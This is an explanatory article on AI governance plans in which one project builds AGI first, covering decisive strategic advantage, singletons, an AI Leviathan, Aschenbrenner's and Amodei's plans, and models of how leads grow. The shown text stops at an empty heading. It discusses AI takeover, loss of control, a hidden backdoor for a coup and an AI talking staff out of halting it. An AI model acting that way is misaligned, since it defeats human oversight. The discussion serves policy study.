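# AI safety plans in which one project builds AGI first, and what would follow

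## What is a theory of victory?

A theory of victory is an account of what winning would look like and how to get there. The term comes from military planning. In AI governance, the field concerned with how governments, companies and other institutions should steer AI development, it means a desired end state for the world and a plausible account of how to reach it.

Many theories of victory for AI assume that one project will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else and use its head start to make the world safe. AGI means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. A project here is an organised effort to build AGI under one chain of command, which a company, a state or a coalition of states might run. A single-project plan is a strategy that works only if one such project builds AGI first and stays ahead.

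### The military term

Brad Roberts's *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (2020) is a study of how the United States might fight a limited war against Russia or China. It starts with a definition of a theory of victory drawn from the dictionary, "a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy." Roberts finds this too loose because it does not separate a theory of victory from a strategy. War colleges teach strategy as the alignment of ends, ways and means, which are what you want, the course of action you choose and the tools you use. A planner can align all three without explaining why the action should produce the outcome. A theory of victory provides that explanation, and Roberts wants planners to write it down so that its assumptions can be tested.

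A 2024 RAND report, for example, compared five theories of victory for a war with China over Taiwan and rated "denial" the most plausible (summarised in Potter, Buchanan and Wesson, 2026, *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries*). Under denial, the United States destroys the ships and aircraft that support the invasion, and China's leaders stop fighting because they conclude that the invasion cannot succeed. The destruction is a course of action, while the theory is the claim about what China's leaders would then conclude, which could be false even if every missile hit its target.

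The phrase has a history in arguments about nuclear war. Colin Gray (1979), in *Nuclear Strategy*, complained that if deterrence failed, an American president could only surrender or proceed without a clear strategy. In a passage that Roberts quotes, Gray added that the United States had no picture of the balance of power after the war, and he asked how anyone could then choose its weapons or plan their use. Many people found talk of winning a nuclear war repellent, and Roberts describes a near taboo on it that persists. But Gray's complaint also applies to less terrible contests, because a planner who can't describe the peace has little basis for deciding how to fight.

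### The version for AI

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, developed the idea of a theory of victory for AI governance in a 2024 post. Victory here means overcoming existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, rather than an enemy army. The group calls the desired end state an "endgame", a term from chess, and pairs it with a strategy for reaching it. It argues for this approach partly on the grounds that aiming at one outcome is easier than avoiding several, and that people who work against one threat may unknowingly undermine work against another.

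They say an endgame must keep humanity's options open and deliver existential security, a state in which existential risk is negligible and stays that way.

The security test is needed because even a small yearly risk accumulates. If the risk of catastrophe is a constant *p* per year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero however small *p* is. Convergence Analysis therefore asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. With a constant risk, the expected time to failure is 1/*p*, so even a thousand years corresponds to a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which leaves almost a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within the first century. If the expected time is three hundred years, that chance is about 28 per cent. A truly "negligible" risk would require a much longer expected time to failure, or a yearly risk that keeps falling.

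Under mutual assured destruction, nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because the target would retaliate. This fails the security test because it protects people only as long as those powers' leaders behave rationally, and Convergence Analysis does not think anyone can count on that indefinitely.

The test about options rules out a world that is safe but dreadful. A dictatorship that no one could overthrow might prevent every AI catastrophe, but it would be a case of lock-in, in which a regime or set of values becomes practically impossible to change. Convergence Analysis prefers an endgame that leaves room for a "long reflection", a secure period in which humanity decides what future it wants before taking irreversible steps. The two tests are in tension because an institution strong enough to suppress a danger for a thousand years will be hard to reform, and if people keep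 the power to reform it, someone malicious or foolish may gain that power.

A strategy has to be plausible and prescribe action. The post's example of an implausible strategy is persuading every major AI company to stop at once voluntarily. Hoping that researchers hit an unforeseen technical barrier doesn't prescribe any action, so it isn't a strategy, even though the barrier might exist. The theory as a whole should also hold up across different scenarios. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an earlier post from the same group, treats a scenario as a combination of uncertain features of the world, such as how soon powerful AI arrives, how fast it then improves and how hard it is to make safe. No single plan is likely to suit every combination, so Convergence Analysis expects a good theory of victory to be a set of conditionals that specify which endgame to pursue in each scenario, and by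 what route.

Bertrand Russell's 1945 proposal shows how the tests apply to a real case. His endgame was an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. His strategy was for the United States to use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament everywhere outside its own alliance, fighting "one or two wars" if necessary, which he thought would be brief. The proposal prescribed action, but its plausibility was questionable. Albert Einstein pointed out that no military leader had suggested the United States could force a Russian surrender without a costly ground invasion of Europe and Asia.

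Convergence Analysis discusses three candidate theories of victory for AI. A moratorium is an enforced international halt to AI development beyond a set threshold. Under an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, keeps a monopoly on advanced AI and so prevents anyone else from building a dangerous system. Defensive acceleration means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, so that defence keeps outpacing attack.

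The list has since grown. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues lay out nine "strategic visions", which differ in how far they centralise AI development, among other things. The choice among them affects policy now. For example, they note that increasing America's lead over China looks less valuable to someone whose vision depends on preserving an international balance of power.

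### What a project would win

It is hard to say when a project has reached AGI. OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would later date the creation of AGI to about that time and perhaps to that model, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests whether AI agents can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, scored Astra at 99.9 per cent when the model could retain its reasoning between moves and at 62.7 per cent on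 the standard test. The foundation added that no score in its closed, rule-bound environments could prove AGI. Competing projects may therefore not agree on when one of them has reached AGI. A single-project plan depends on whether the leading project can do things that its rivals can neither match nor prevent.

Most such plans extend beyond AGI to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every domain. They also depend on alignment, making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. A project does not win by building superintelligence without aligning it, because the AI's aims then prevail over the project's.

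An intelligence explosion might lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. AI systems take over the research that improves AI, and the improved systems then form a larger and better research workforce that builds still better systems. But each further improvement tends to be harder to find. Researchers express the balance between these two effects as a number, *r*, called the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, holds steady if it is 1, and slows if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, and calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared,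 the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They call the evidence preliminary. Progress could also be held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments or by the months that a large training run takes.

A project's lead is the time a rival needs to reach the capability the project has today. Because a lead is measured in time, it can stay the same length while the gap in capability widens. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

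If the front-runner's lead grows large enough, it has a decisive strategic advantage, which EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as enough superiority for complete world domination. The entry adds that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy, possibly including safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. Convergence Analysis says the United States had at least the threat of such an advantage during its nuclear monopoly. By the stricter standard, that looks doubtful because, as Einstein argued, the United States could have ruined the Soviet Union with bombs but would have needed an army to rule it.

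A project that fully used a decisive advantage would create a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition is deliberately broad, so a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself. A singleton may contain a great variety of independent people and groups, as a liberal state does.

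Bostrom holds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A singleton can solve coordination problems that independent powers cannot, especially arms races. The danger is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When a single state goes bad today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene, and more successful societies offer a model for reform. Nobody under a bad singleton would have these remedies, and Bostrom thinks that with good enough surveillance it might last forever. He also notes that a singleton need not result from a victory. If people set one up before any state or group gained a decisive technological advantage, it could share the benefits more equally.

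### Arriving first, staying ahead, and doing good

These terms separate three claims that people often run together: that one project will build AGI first, that its lead will last, and that its victory will be good. Convergence Analysis itself moves quickly from the first to the second. It argues that an actor with transformative AI would have a decisive strategic advantage over actors without it and could "presumably" enforce a moratorium indefinitely. The word "presumably" marks an assumption that the actor would keep its advantage forever.

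If AGI is built, one project will build it first, barring a tie. A single-project plan also requires that project to know it has won and to have enough of a lead to act before others catch up.

Building AGI first does not guarantee a lasting lead. The United States was the only country able to make atomic bombs in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Chan and colleagues think that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, but they also say that the spread of the technology to others could help preserve checks on power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, argues that racing without safeguards brings no durable advantage because AI spreads so rapidly. Trained models are files, which thieves can copy and developers can publish. Much of the disagreement is about whether the leader improves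 faster than its improvements reach everyone else.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argues that racing to build it is self-defeating for that very reason. According to the paper, a race increases the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. A state that expects its rival to gain permanent supremacy soon has a reason to attack before that happens, and Chan and colleagues also worry about such pre-emptive action.

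Suppose all three claims hold: one project builds AGI first, nobody catches up, and the outcome is good, meaning that the danger of catastrophe has passed and humanity's options remain open. Somebody still has to choose among those options. Bostrom's definition requires one agency at the top, which could be an electorate, a general, a company's board or a machine. Convergence Analysis concedes that the AI Leviathan is "clearly underspecified", and asks who should build it, when it should receive its powers, and how to ensure that it represents humanity's collective interests. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion begins. A single-project plan therefore needs to specify, while the race is still open, who will decide what happens after it is won.

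## Which plans depend on one project winning?

The best-known single-project plans differ on who wins. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a project led by the United States government wins. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a coalition of democracies to win. Convergence Analysis leaves open who would build its AI Leviathan. These plans share a set of beliefs about how much the winner would gain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls these beliefs the dominance doctrine.

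### The dominance doctrine

Amadori and colleagues collected statements by researchers, company heads and policy analysts, and sorted them by what the speakers expect from superintelligence. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build it to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of it, and then to die out or lose any say over its own future. The replacement doctrine covers those who expect AI to do much of today's human work without overturning the economy or the system of states. Many experts hedge between these views.

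The dominance and extinction camps both think superintelligence may be only years away, expect an intelligence explosion, and accept that nobody could restrain a superintelligence once it had escaped control. They disagree about whether developers will learn to control it in time. Anyone who backs a single-project plan therefore has to be optimistic about alignment while sharing the extinction camp's other concerns.

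The argument for dominance begins with the claim that, in an intelligence explosion, even a small lead grows until no rival can catch up. The leader then uses its AI to develop military technology. Amadori and colleagues list the weapons proponents have in mind. The important ones would defeat nuclear deterrence: missile defences that could stop a retaliatory strike, and cyberattacks that could disable the other side's means of retaliating. With these, the leader could disarm its rivals easily and at little risk to itself. It could then shut down every other AI programme by threat or force, the kind of move that AI safety writers call a pivotal act.

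Some proponents hope to avoid such a strike by having a coalition of democracies get ahead and then use diplomatic pressure to stop the spread of advanced AI. Amadori and colleagues point out that these proponents treat China as a serious contender and do not confidently predict that the coalition will win. The proponents claim to know how to improve the odds in a race they think is already under way, which is weaker than claiming to have a route to safety.

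Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI company in London, so they are not neutral about this doctrine. But their footnotes quote its proponents directly, and those quotations are strong evidence on their own. For example, Anthropic told investors in a pitch deck that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Anthropic sounds less certain in a policy paper about the United States and China in 2028, where it urges America and its allies not to squander their advantage or make it easier for China to catch up.

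Amadori and colleagues warn that a state that won might not stay united, because whoever controlled the AI could bypass the courts, the legislature and the army. One engineer might be able to carry out a coup by planting a hidden backdoor in the system. The plans that name a country as the winner mostly treat it as a single actor.

### Bostrom's front-runner and the AI Leviathan

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the front-runner more as a problem than as a hope. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of the book's pages on collaboration, describes his model of a race in which several projects are close to building AI and the first to succeed gets a large reward. Each team's performance is its capability, which combines ability and luck, minus a penalty for its safety precautions. A team that takes fewer precautions is more likely to win, so competition pushes every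 team to take fewer.

The summary adds, as a correction, that a race in this model erodes safety without necessarily driving it to zero, because a team that spends nothing on safety may win the race but get an outcome worth nothing to it. If a team cares only about its own victory, and dropping its precautions would cut the chance of a good outcome from 80 per cent to 20, it would need to quadruple its chance of winning to break even.

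Bostrom's remedy is for the projects to collaborate, and to start early, while nobody knows which project will be ahead and so would lose by sharing. They may also give up less by sharing than it seems, since a person who already has enormous wealth gains little from doubling it. But early on, few people think AI is important enough to negotiate over. So for now Bostrom proposes a more modest "common good principle", that people should develop superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity and in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals".

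The principle is a partial answer to what should follow the win, but it doesn't settle who judges which ideals are widely shared, or what happens to a winner who ignores them. One member of the reading group objected that everyone would endorse the principle beforehand, but whoever gained an advantage would then decline to share that advantage. The principle probably does more good if a project writes it into binding commitments while the project could still lose.

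Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in the summary, objected that many of Bostrom's proposals assume AI will improve easily once researchers get close. For example, Bostrom suggests that an international project might need almost complete isolation from the outside world. Brundage replied that such secrecy makes less sense if building AI takes long, incremental work. Single-project plans in general depend on the same assumption, because if progress comes in small steps that everyone can follow, there may be no point at which one project wins.

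The AI Leviathan plan is more explicit about how the winner would use its position. Convergence Analysis draws the idea from the economist Samuel Hammond's essays *AI and Leviathan* and from Bostrom's discussion of a global enforcement agency. The first developer of a sufficiently powerful and well-controlled AI could set up the Leviathan alone, by force or by exceptionally skilful diplomacy. Several developers could also create it together, to avoid the dangers of each having its own powerful AI. The Leviathan would stop anyone else from building dangerous AI.

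Hammond argues for a "bounded" Leviathan that humanity could still control, though Convergence Analysis warns that the limits might weaken its enforcement.

The group also offers a test of whether the Leviathan is worth attempting. The test rejects the Leviathan if the first such AI is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan. It should instead compare the two plans' chances of success. Suppose the first system has a 30 per cent chance of going wrong and a moratorium has a 20 per cent chance of holding. The test rejects the Leviathan, even though it would work 70 per cent of the time and the moratorium only 20. Even comparing the chances of success would favour the Leviathan too much, because one that obeyed its makers perfectly could still lock in their mistakes, while people might get a second try after a failed moratorium.

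### A project run by the United States

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls the state-led effort in *Situational Awareness* "the Project". He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". In the passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he argues that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. He expects the resulting military advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, since robot factories might, for example, build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He thinks China would be a formidable opponent once its government mobilised.

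Aschenbrenner says more than most about the aftermath. He proposes that once it is clear the United States will win decisively, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. In his view, they would have no better option, since they would know they could not win. The offer is also meant to prevent a last-ditch attempt to sabotage the American project.

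However, evidence strong enough to convince China's leaders that they have lost would also show them that their last chance to act is now. They would also have to trust the promise. Once the United States had a decisive advantage, China could not hold it to the bargain, and American leaders who had not made the promise might see little reason to keep it. The deal could still work if the United States gave up something in advance that it could not take back, such as sole control over the computing power it needs to stay ahead, but that would mean giving up part of what it was racing for.

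The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government project in its 2024 report. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to racing to AGI and acquiring it. The quoted recommendation sets no goal beyond acquiring AGI.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also less encouraging than it sounds. The project's Interim Committee began advising the president on nuclear energy in 1945, the year the United States dropped the bomb. Its first duty was to advise on using the bomb against Japan. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. Other scientists on the project disagreed with them and objected in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition. An AGI programme built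 on this model would put off deciding what to do with AGI until it had nearly built it, and would then give the people who understood the technology an advisory role.

### What a safer state project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. She argues that a careless project could do more damage to national security than leaving things as they are, and proposes seven safety features for a more careful one. She based them partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

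Several of the features are ways to stop the project. Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the authority to approve or block its main steps. A supermajority of the board would have to agree before training starts, after its first stage, before staff use a new model internally, and before the model gets access to more data or systems. To win each vote, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

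Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run immediately, but prolonging the halt would need more senior approval. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. One designated person would carry out the order, and would avoid contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to talk people out of things. The president could also order a halt, but would have to do so through the same person because the data centre would have no connection to outside networks.

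Staff would also report dangerous capabilities through protected channels, an audit team would check the safety work, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The board would limit how far AI systems could run the project's research. A geopolitics division would prepare for crises such as a rival's threat of military action, the theft of the model or an internal power grab. Outside the project, a national laboratory would develop ways to verify a treaty limiting AI, so that the United States could still choose an agreement over a race.

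These features would do more to help the project abandon the race than to govern a victory. Hastings-Woodhouse says that getting to AGI first is not enough of a plan, and that leaders should work out from the beginning how to use a decisive advantage without violence, without taking away adversaries' sovereignty and without provoking retaliation. She concedes that this may prove impossible, in which case the project should give up the goal and turn to diplomacy. Her board, however, would rule only on technical safety as far as possible. The wider policy establishment and the geopolitics division would still decide how to use AI for strategic ends, and she leaves the danger of concentrated power outside her paper's scope. If the board approved a safe superintelligence, nothing in her design would check what the president did with it.

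### A coalition of democracies

In Amodei's plan, which he called the "entente", an alliance would win. He set it out in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), in a passage that *The Hopium Wars* reproduces. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly and slow its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Cold War ended.

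*The Hopium Wars* is a reply by Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT. He argues that if the West pursues the entente, China will almost certainly race as well, and both sides will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so both sides would lose no matter which finished first. He notes that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that AI could take over but predict that its makers will keep control.

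A simple calculation shows how much depends on that prediction, and where other things matter too. Let *q* be the chance that the first superintelligence escapes control. Suppose a controlled win is worth 1 to a country, a controlled win by its rival is worth *L*, which is less than 1, and loss of control is worth 0. If two equally matched countries race, each can expect (1 − *q*)(1 + *L*)/2. A country that drops out while the other carries on can expect (1 − *q*)*L*. Racing is therefore better than dropping out alone, however dangerous the race is, as long as *q* is below 1 and dropping out doesn't change it. But if *q* is 50 per cent and *L* is 0.2, the race is worth only 0.3 to each country, so both should prefer any agreement to stop that is worth more than that. One of Tegmark's readers similarly argued that the winning move is to agree, which is different from refusing to play.

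Tegmark can answer that *q* depends on whether countries race, because racing makes developers careless. Suppose the chance of losing control is 90 per cent in a race but 30 per cent if only one country continues, without pressure. With *L* still at 0.2, racing is worth 0.06 and dropping out is worth 0.14. But if a country's leaders think a rival's victory would be as bad as losing control, *L* is 0 and dropping out is worth nothing to them. Another reader observed that much of the dispute between Tegmark and Amodei is about how a rival dictatorship compares with an uncontrolled machine.

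Tegmark's alternative is to develop "tool AI", controllable systems that help with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft. A company could build AGI only after showing quantitatively that the system would stay under control. Once the United States and China both adopted such standards, they would have reason to press other countries to do the same.

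Amodei restated his position in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a sequel to the first essay. He still wants to arm democracies with AI and to deny China chips, chip-making tools and data centres. He worries that self-improving AI could give the leader a runaway advantage. If the United States and its democratic allies achieved predominance, he writes, they could contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI, as well as defend themselves.

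He says less than he did in 2024 about bringing the autocracies into a bargain, and more about the danger from the winners. His list of who might misuse AI to seize power starts with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies competitive in AI, and also includes AI companies. He would forbid democratic governments to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He also fears a drone army with too few "fingers on the button", because a handful of people could then use it without anyone else's cooperation. His remedies include oversight by branches of government other than the executive, and an international taboo on the worst uses of AI. He is sceptical about most other kinds of international cooperation on AI.

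On control, Amodei rejects the views that disaster is inevitable and that theory shows it is probable. He thinks the odds are good if people act carefully. A list of estimates that Amadori and colleagues reprint from Wikipedia gives his probability of catastrophe as 10 to 25 per cent, which includes catastrophe from deliberate misuse. That is far below the probability Tegmark's argument requires, but it is a large risk to accept in order to win.

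### The plans side by side

| Plan | Who wins | How | What the win is for | What follows the win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Whichever project is first, ideally a collaboration | Rapid improvement once AI gets close | The benefit of all humanity | Widely shared gains, with nobody named to enforce the principle |
| AI Leviathan | The first developer, or several together | A well-controlled AI enforces a monopoly | Stopping all other dangerous AI | Existential security, with control of the Leviathan unsettled |
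| Aschenbrenner's Project | The United States government | A lead of months in an intelligence explosion | Decisive military superiority | A deal with adversaries: noninterference and shared benefits in return for limits on AI |
| Amodei's entente, 2024 | A coalition of democracies | Fast scaling and control of chips | Military superiority and the spread of democracy | Adversaries stop competing and share the benefits, an "eternal 1991" |
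| Amodei, 2026 | The United States and its democratic allies | Denying China chips, and using AI for defence | Defence against autocracies | Containment of autocracies, limits on democracies and an international taboo |
| US-China Commission | The United States | A programme like the Manhattan Project | Acquiring AGI | Nothing in the words quoted |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's safer project | The United States government | Centralised development with power to pause | National security | Peaceful use that leaves adversaries sovereign, or diplomacy if that is impossible |

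The most detailed entries in the last column cover what happens to the losers. Aschenbrenner and Hastings-Woodhouse would both let rival states keep governing themselves. That is hard to reconcile with a possibility in Amodei's 2026 essay, which suggests that autocracy may not be an acceptable form of government at all once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable after the Industrial Revolution. He offers this as a stronger version of his view, not as a demand. Even so, a Chinese leader deciding whether to accept a deal would want to know which of these positions the winner held.

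### Companies, governments and the power to merge them

When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in September 2025, private companies were doing most AI development in the United States with very little government oversight. A 2023 executive order had required companies that trained large models to share their safety results with the government. She describes the order as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI. The government revoked it in January 2025.

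The government might not need to nationalise these companies to create a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that it could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. If the government took most of the necessary computing power for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the act would allow this in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

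In January 2026, Amodei complained that many American policymakers saw nothing to worry about in rapid AI progress, and that some denied any risk. His company was by then supplying AI to US intelligence and defence agencies. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

Amodei ranks China second to the United States in AI capabilities and several years behind in its ability to mass-produce advanced chips. He expects the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within those years, so he considers chip sales very important. In 2024, Aschenbrenner treated full Chinese mobilisation as still to come. Both plans therefore rely on an American lead that depends partly on the Chinese government's decisions.

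## Could the winner's lead become permanent?

A project that builds AGI first starts with a lead of weeks or months, and a single-project plan depends on that lead becoming permanent. On the usual account, AI is improving so fast that a lead in time becomes a gap in capability. That gap brings economic or military superiority, which then lasts. Critics often dispute only one of these steps.

### From months ahead to times ahead

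Suppose a project's AI doubles in capability every *d* months, and a rival follows the same path *L* months behind. The leader is *L*/*d* doublings ahead, so its AI is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the rival's. With a four-month lead and a four-month doubling time, the leader's AI is twice as capable. If AI takes over AI research and capability doubles every month, the same lead equals four doublings, and the leader's AI is 16 times as capable.

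The gap widens because the leader speeds up first. For four months it doubles its capability every month, while the rival still doubles once every four. The leader then runs out of easy improvements and returns to its old pace, just as the rival begins its own four months of fast progress. By the end of them, the leader is again only twice as capable as the rival. So in this model, an intelligence explosion widens the gap only temporarily. For the lead to become permanent, the leader has to secure its position while the gap is wide, or its lead in months has to grow.

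A gap on a capability measure is also different from a gap in power. Researchers often measure progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. A leader 16 times ahead on that scale gets as much from one chip as its rival gets from sixteen. How much that helps in a war depends on what the extra capability can do and on whether the AI has resources such as factories, weapons and people who carry out its instructions. There may also be thresholds. For example, whether a gap is decisive could depend less on its size than on whether it lets the leader find every enemy submarine.

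### How large a gap would be decisive?

Supporters of racing often seem to imagine that whoever reaches a certain level of AI will dominate anyone even one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step has to be decisive. They accept that very advanced AI would probably dominate a country with today's AI, but think it might not dominate one whose AI was only slightly worse. In their example, a leader at level 30 might be able to dominate only competitors at level 15 or below. If each level were one doubling, a project with a four-month lead would have to double its AI's capability about every eight days to open a gap that wide.

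Another argument against a permanent lead draws on work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, the kind that change a whole economy. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and armies rarely turn a new technology into dominance quickly. Robotics has progressed comparatively slowly, so a country with advanced AI might not be able to make enough weapons before its rivals caught up. It would then need a lead big enough to defeat their nuclear deterrent some other way.

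Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from history against the view that only a sudden jump in capability could put one project in charge of the world. He wrote that a thirty-year lead in technology probably wasn't enough to conquer everyone else for much of history, but probably was during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI brings similar changes 10 to 100 times faster, and the lead a conqueror needs shrinks in proportion, then a lead of between about four months and three years would be enough. Kokotajlo thought leads of that length were reasonably common.

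On both views, the outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, but they differ on whether a few months could ever contain enough progress. The Industrial Revolution is a difficult precedent for Kokotajlo's view because no country conquered the world during it. He argued that spies and copiers then had decades and an entire economy to steal from, whereas a single AI company could keep its ideas secret for the few years, or even months, that mattered.

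Doubts about a decisive victory may not be enough to stop a race. Because of these doubts, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same payoff each country gets if neither races. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in their table, as in the calculation about Tegmark's "suicide race", a country whose rival races still does better by racing too. Their case against racing therefore also depends on their claim that a country can influence whether its rival races.

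### Leads in ideas and leads in months

Kokotajlo later decided that his argument had a serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in time with a lead measured in ideas, meaning the number of discoveries a project has that others lack.

He compares the leader and its rival to two identical cars accelerating down a slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The formula above also assumes a constant time lag, which is what happens if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself.

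Suppose the leader makes only 10 per cent of its discoveries in-house and gets the other 90 per cent from public research, which its rivals can also use. Its lead in discoveries still grows a little, but its lead in time shrinks sharply because everyone is advancing faster. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

In the earlier example, the leader has a four-month lead and a four-month doubling time, which makes it twice as capable as its rival under the formula. If public research makes everyone's progress four times faster, the doubling time falls to one month, but the lead also falls to about one month because the rival covers the old gap four times faster. The leader is still only twice as capable. It becomes 16 times as capable only if the speed-up comes from discoveries it keeps to itself.

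Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely progress is distributed, but he still thought that a single company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to gain one. One reader pointed out that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as AI research does, so secrets might become easier to keep relative to the pace of discovery. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

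### Could one project accelerate alone?

Whether the lead becomes permanent depends a lot on whether the leader can speed up by itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) says that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government if the intelligence explosion were large enough. How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the fast progress continues, and how much the project can do without outsiders. Forethought thinks the evidence doesn't rule out an explosion that is extreme in all three respects. A superintelligence might then quickly automate almost the whole economy, build an army, or disarm other powers without bloodshed.

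Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to end up in this position, because its own government starts with far more hard power and can monitor the company and take it over. A government project has no such authority above it, but other countries could still threaten war, or withhold parts needed for chipmaking, unless the leading country shared the model with them.

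*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development, each with its own time lags: better software, better chips, and more chips. The software loop can run in data centres the project already has. The two chip loops involve suppliers and factories in several countries, which can slow the leader down, sell to its rivals, or ask for something in return for their cooperation. A software explosion is therefore much more likely to leave one project far ahead, though it may also end sooner if the project can't get more chips for its experiments.

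*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports signs that AI now speeds up AI research, but it distinguishes this feedback loop from a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to make progress speed up without any growth in human labour, computing power for training or other outside inputs. Almost every technology contributes to its own improvement in some way, as computers help engineers to design better computers, but few reach self-sustaining acceleration. Even fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee it, though some people treat full automation as sufficient. If the returns to research effort are too low, progress might keep accelerating only while the project keeps buying more chips.

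A project that needs ever more chips to keep accelerating has to raise money, build power stations and place orders, all of which its rivals can see and copy. They may see very little if its acceleration sustains itself without a growing supply of chips. A company's report that AI writes much of its code, or does some of its research, isn't enough to tell whether its acceleration sustains itself.

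Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that even a fast intelligence explosion might not give anyone a decisive advantage, because the project has to stay in control of its AI. The faster the systems improve, and the more of the work they do, the less time people have to check them.

### Copying and theft

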